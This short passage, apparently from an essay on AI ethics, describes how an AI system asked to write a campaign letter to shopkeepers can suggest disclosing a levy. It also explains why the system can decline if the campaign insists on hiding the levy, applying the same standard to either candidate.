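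Even an AI system that sees only one request can ask what else is in the programme, suggest adding a sentence about the levy and a link, and then write the letter. If the campaign replies that shopkeepers mustn't find out about the levy, the system has a good reason to decline, and it would have the same reason if the request came from the candidate's opponent.
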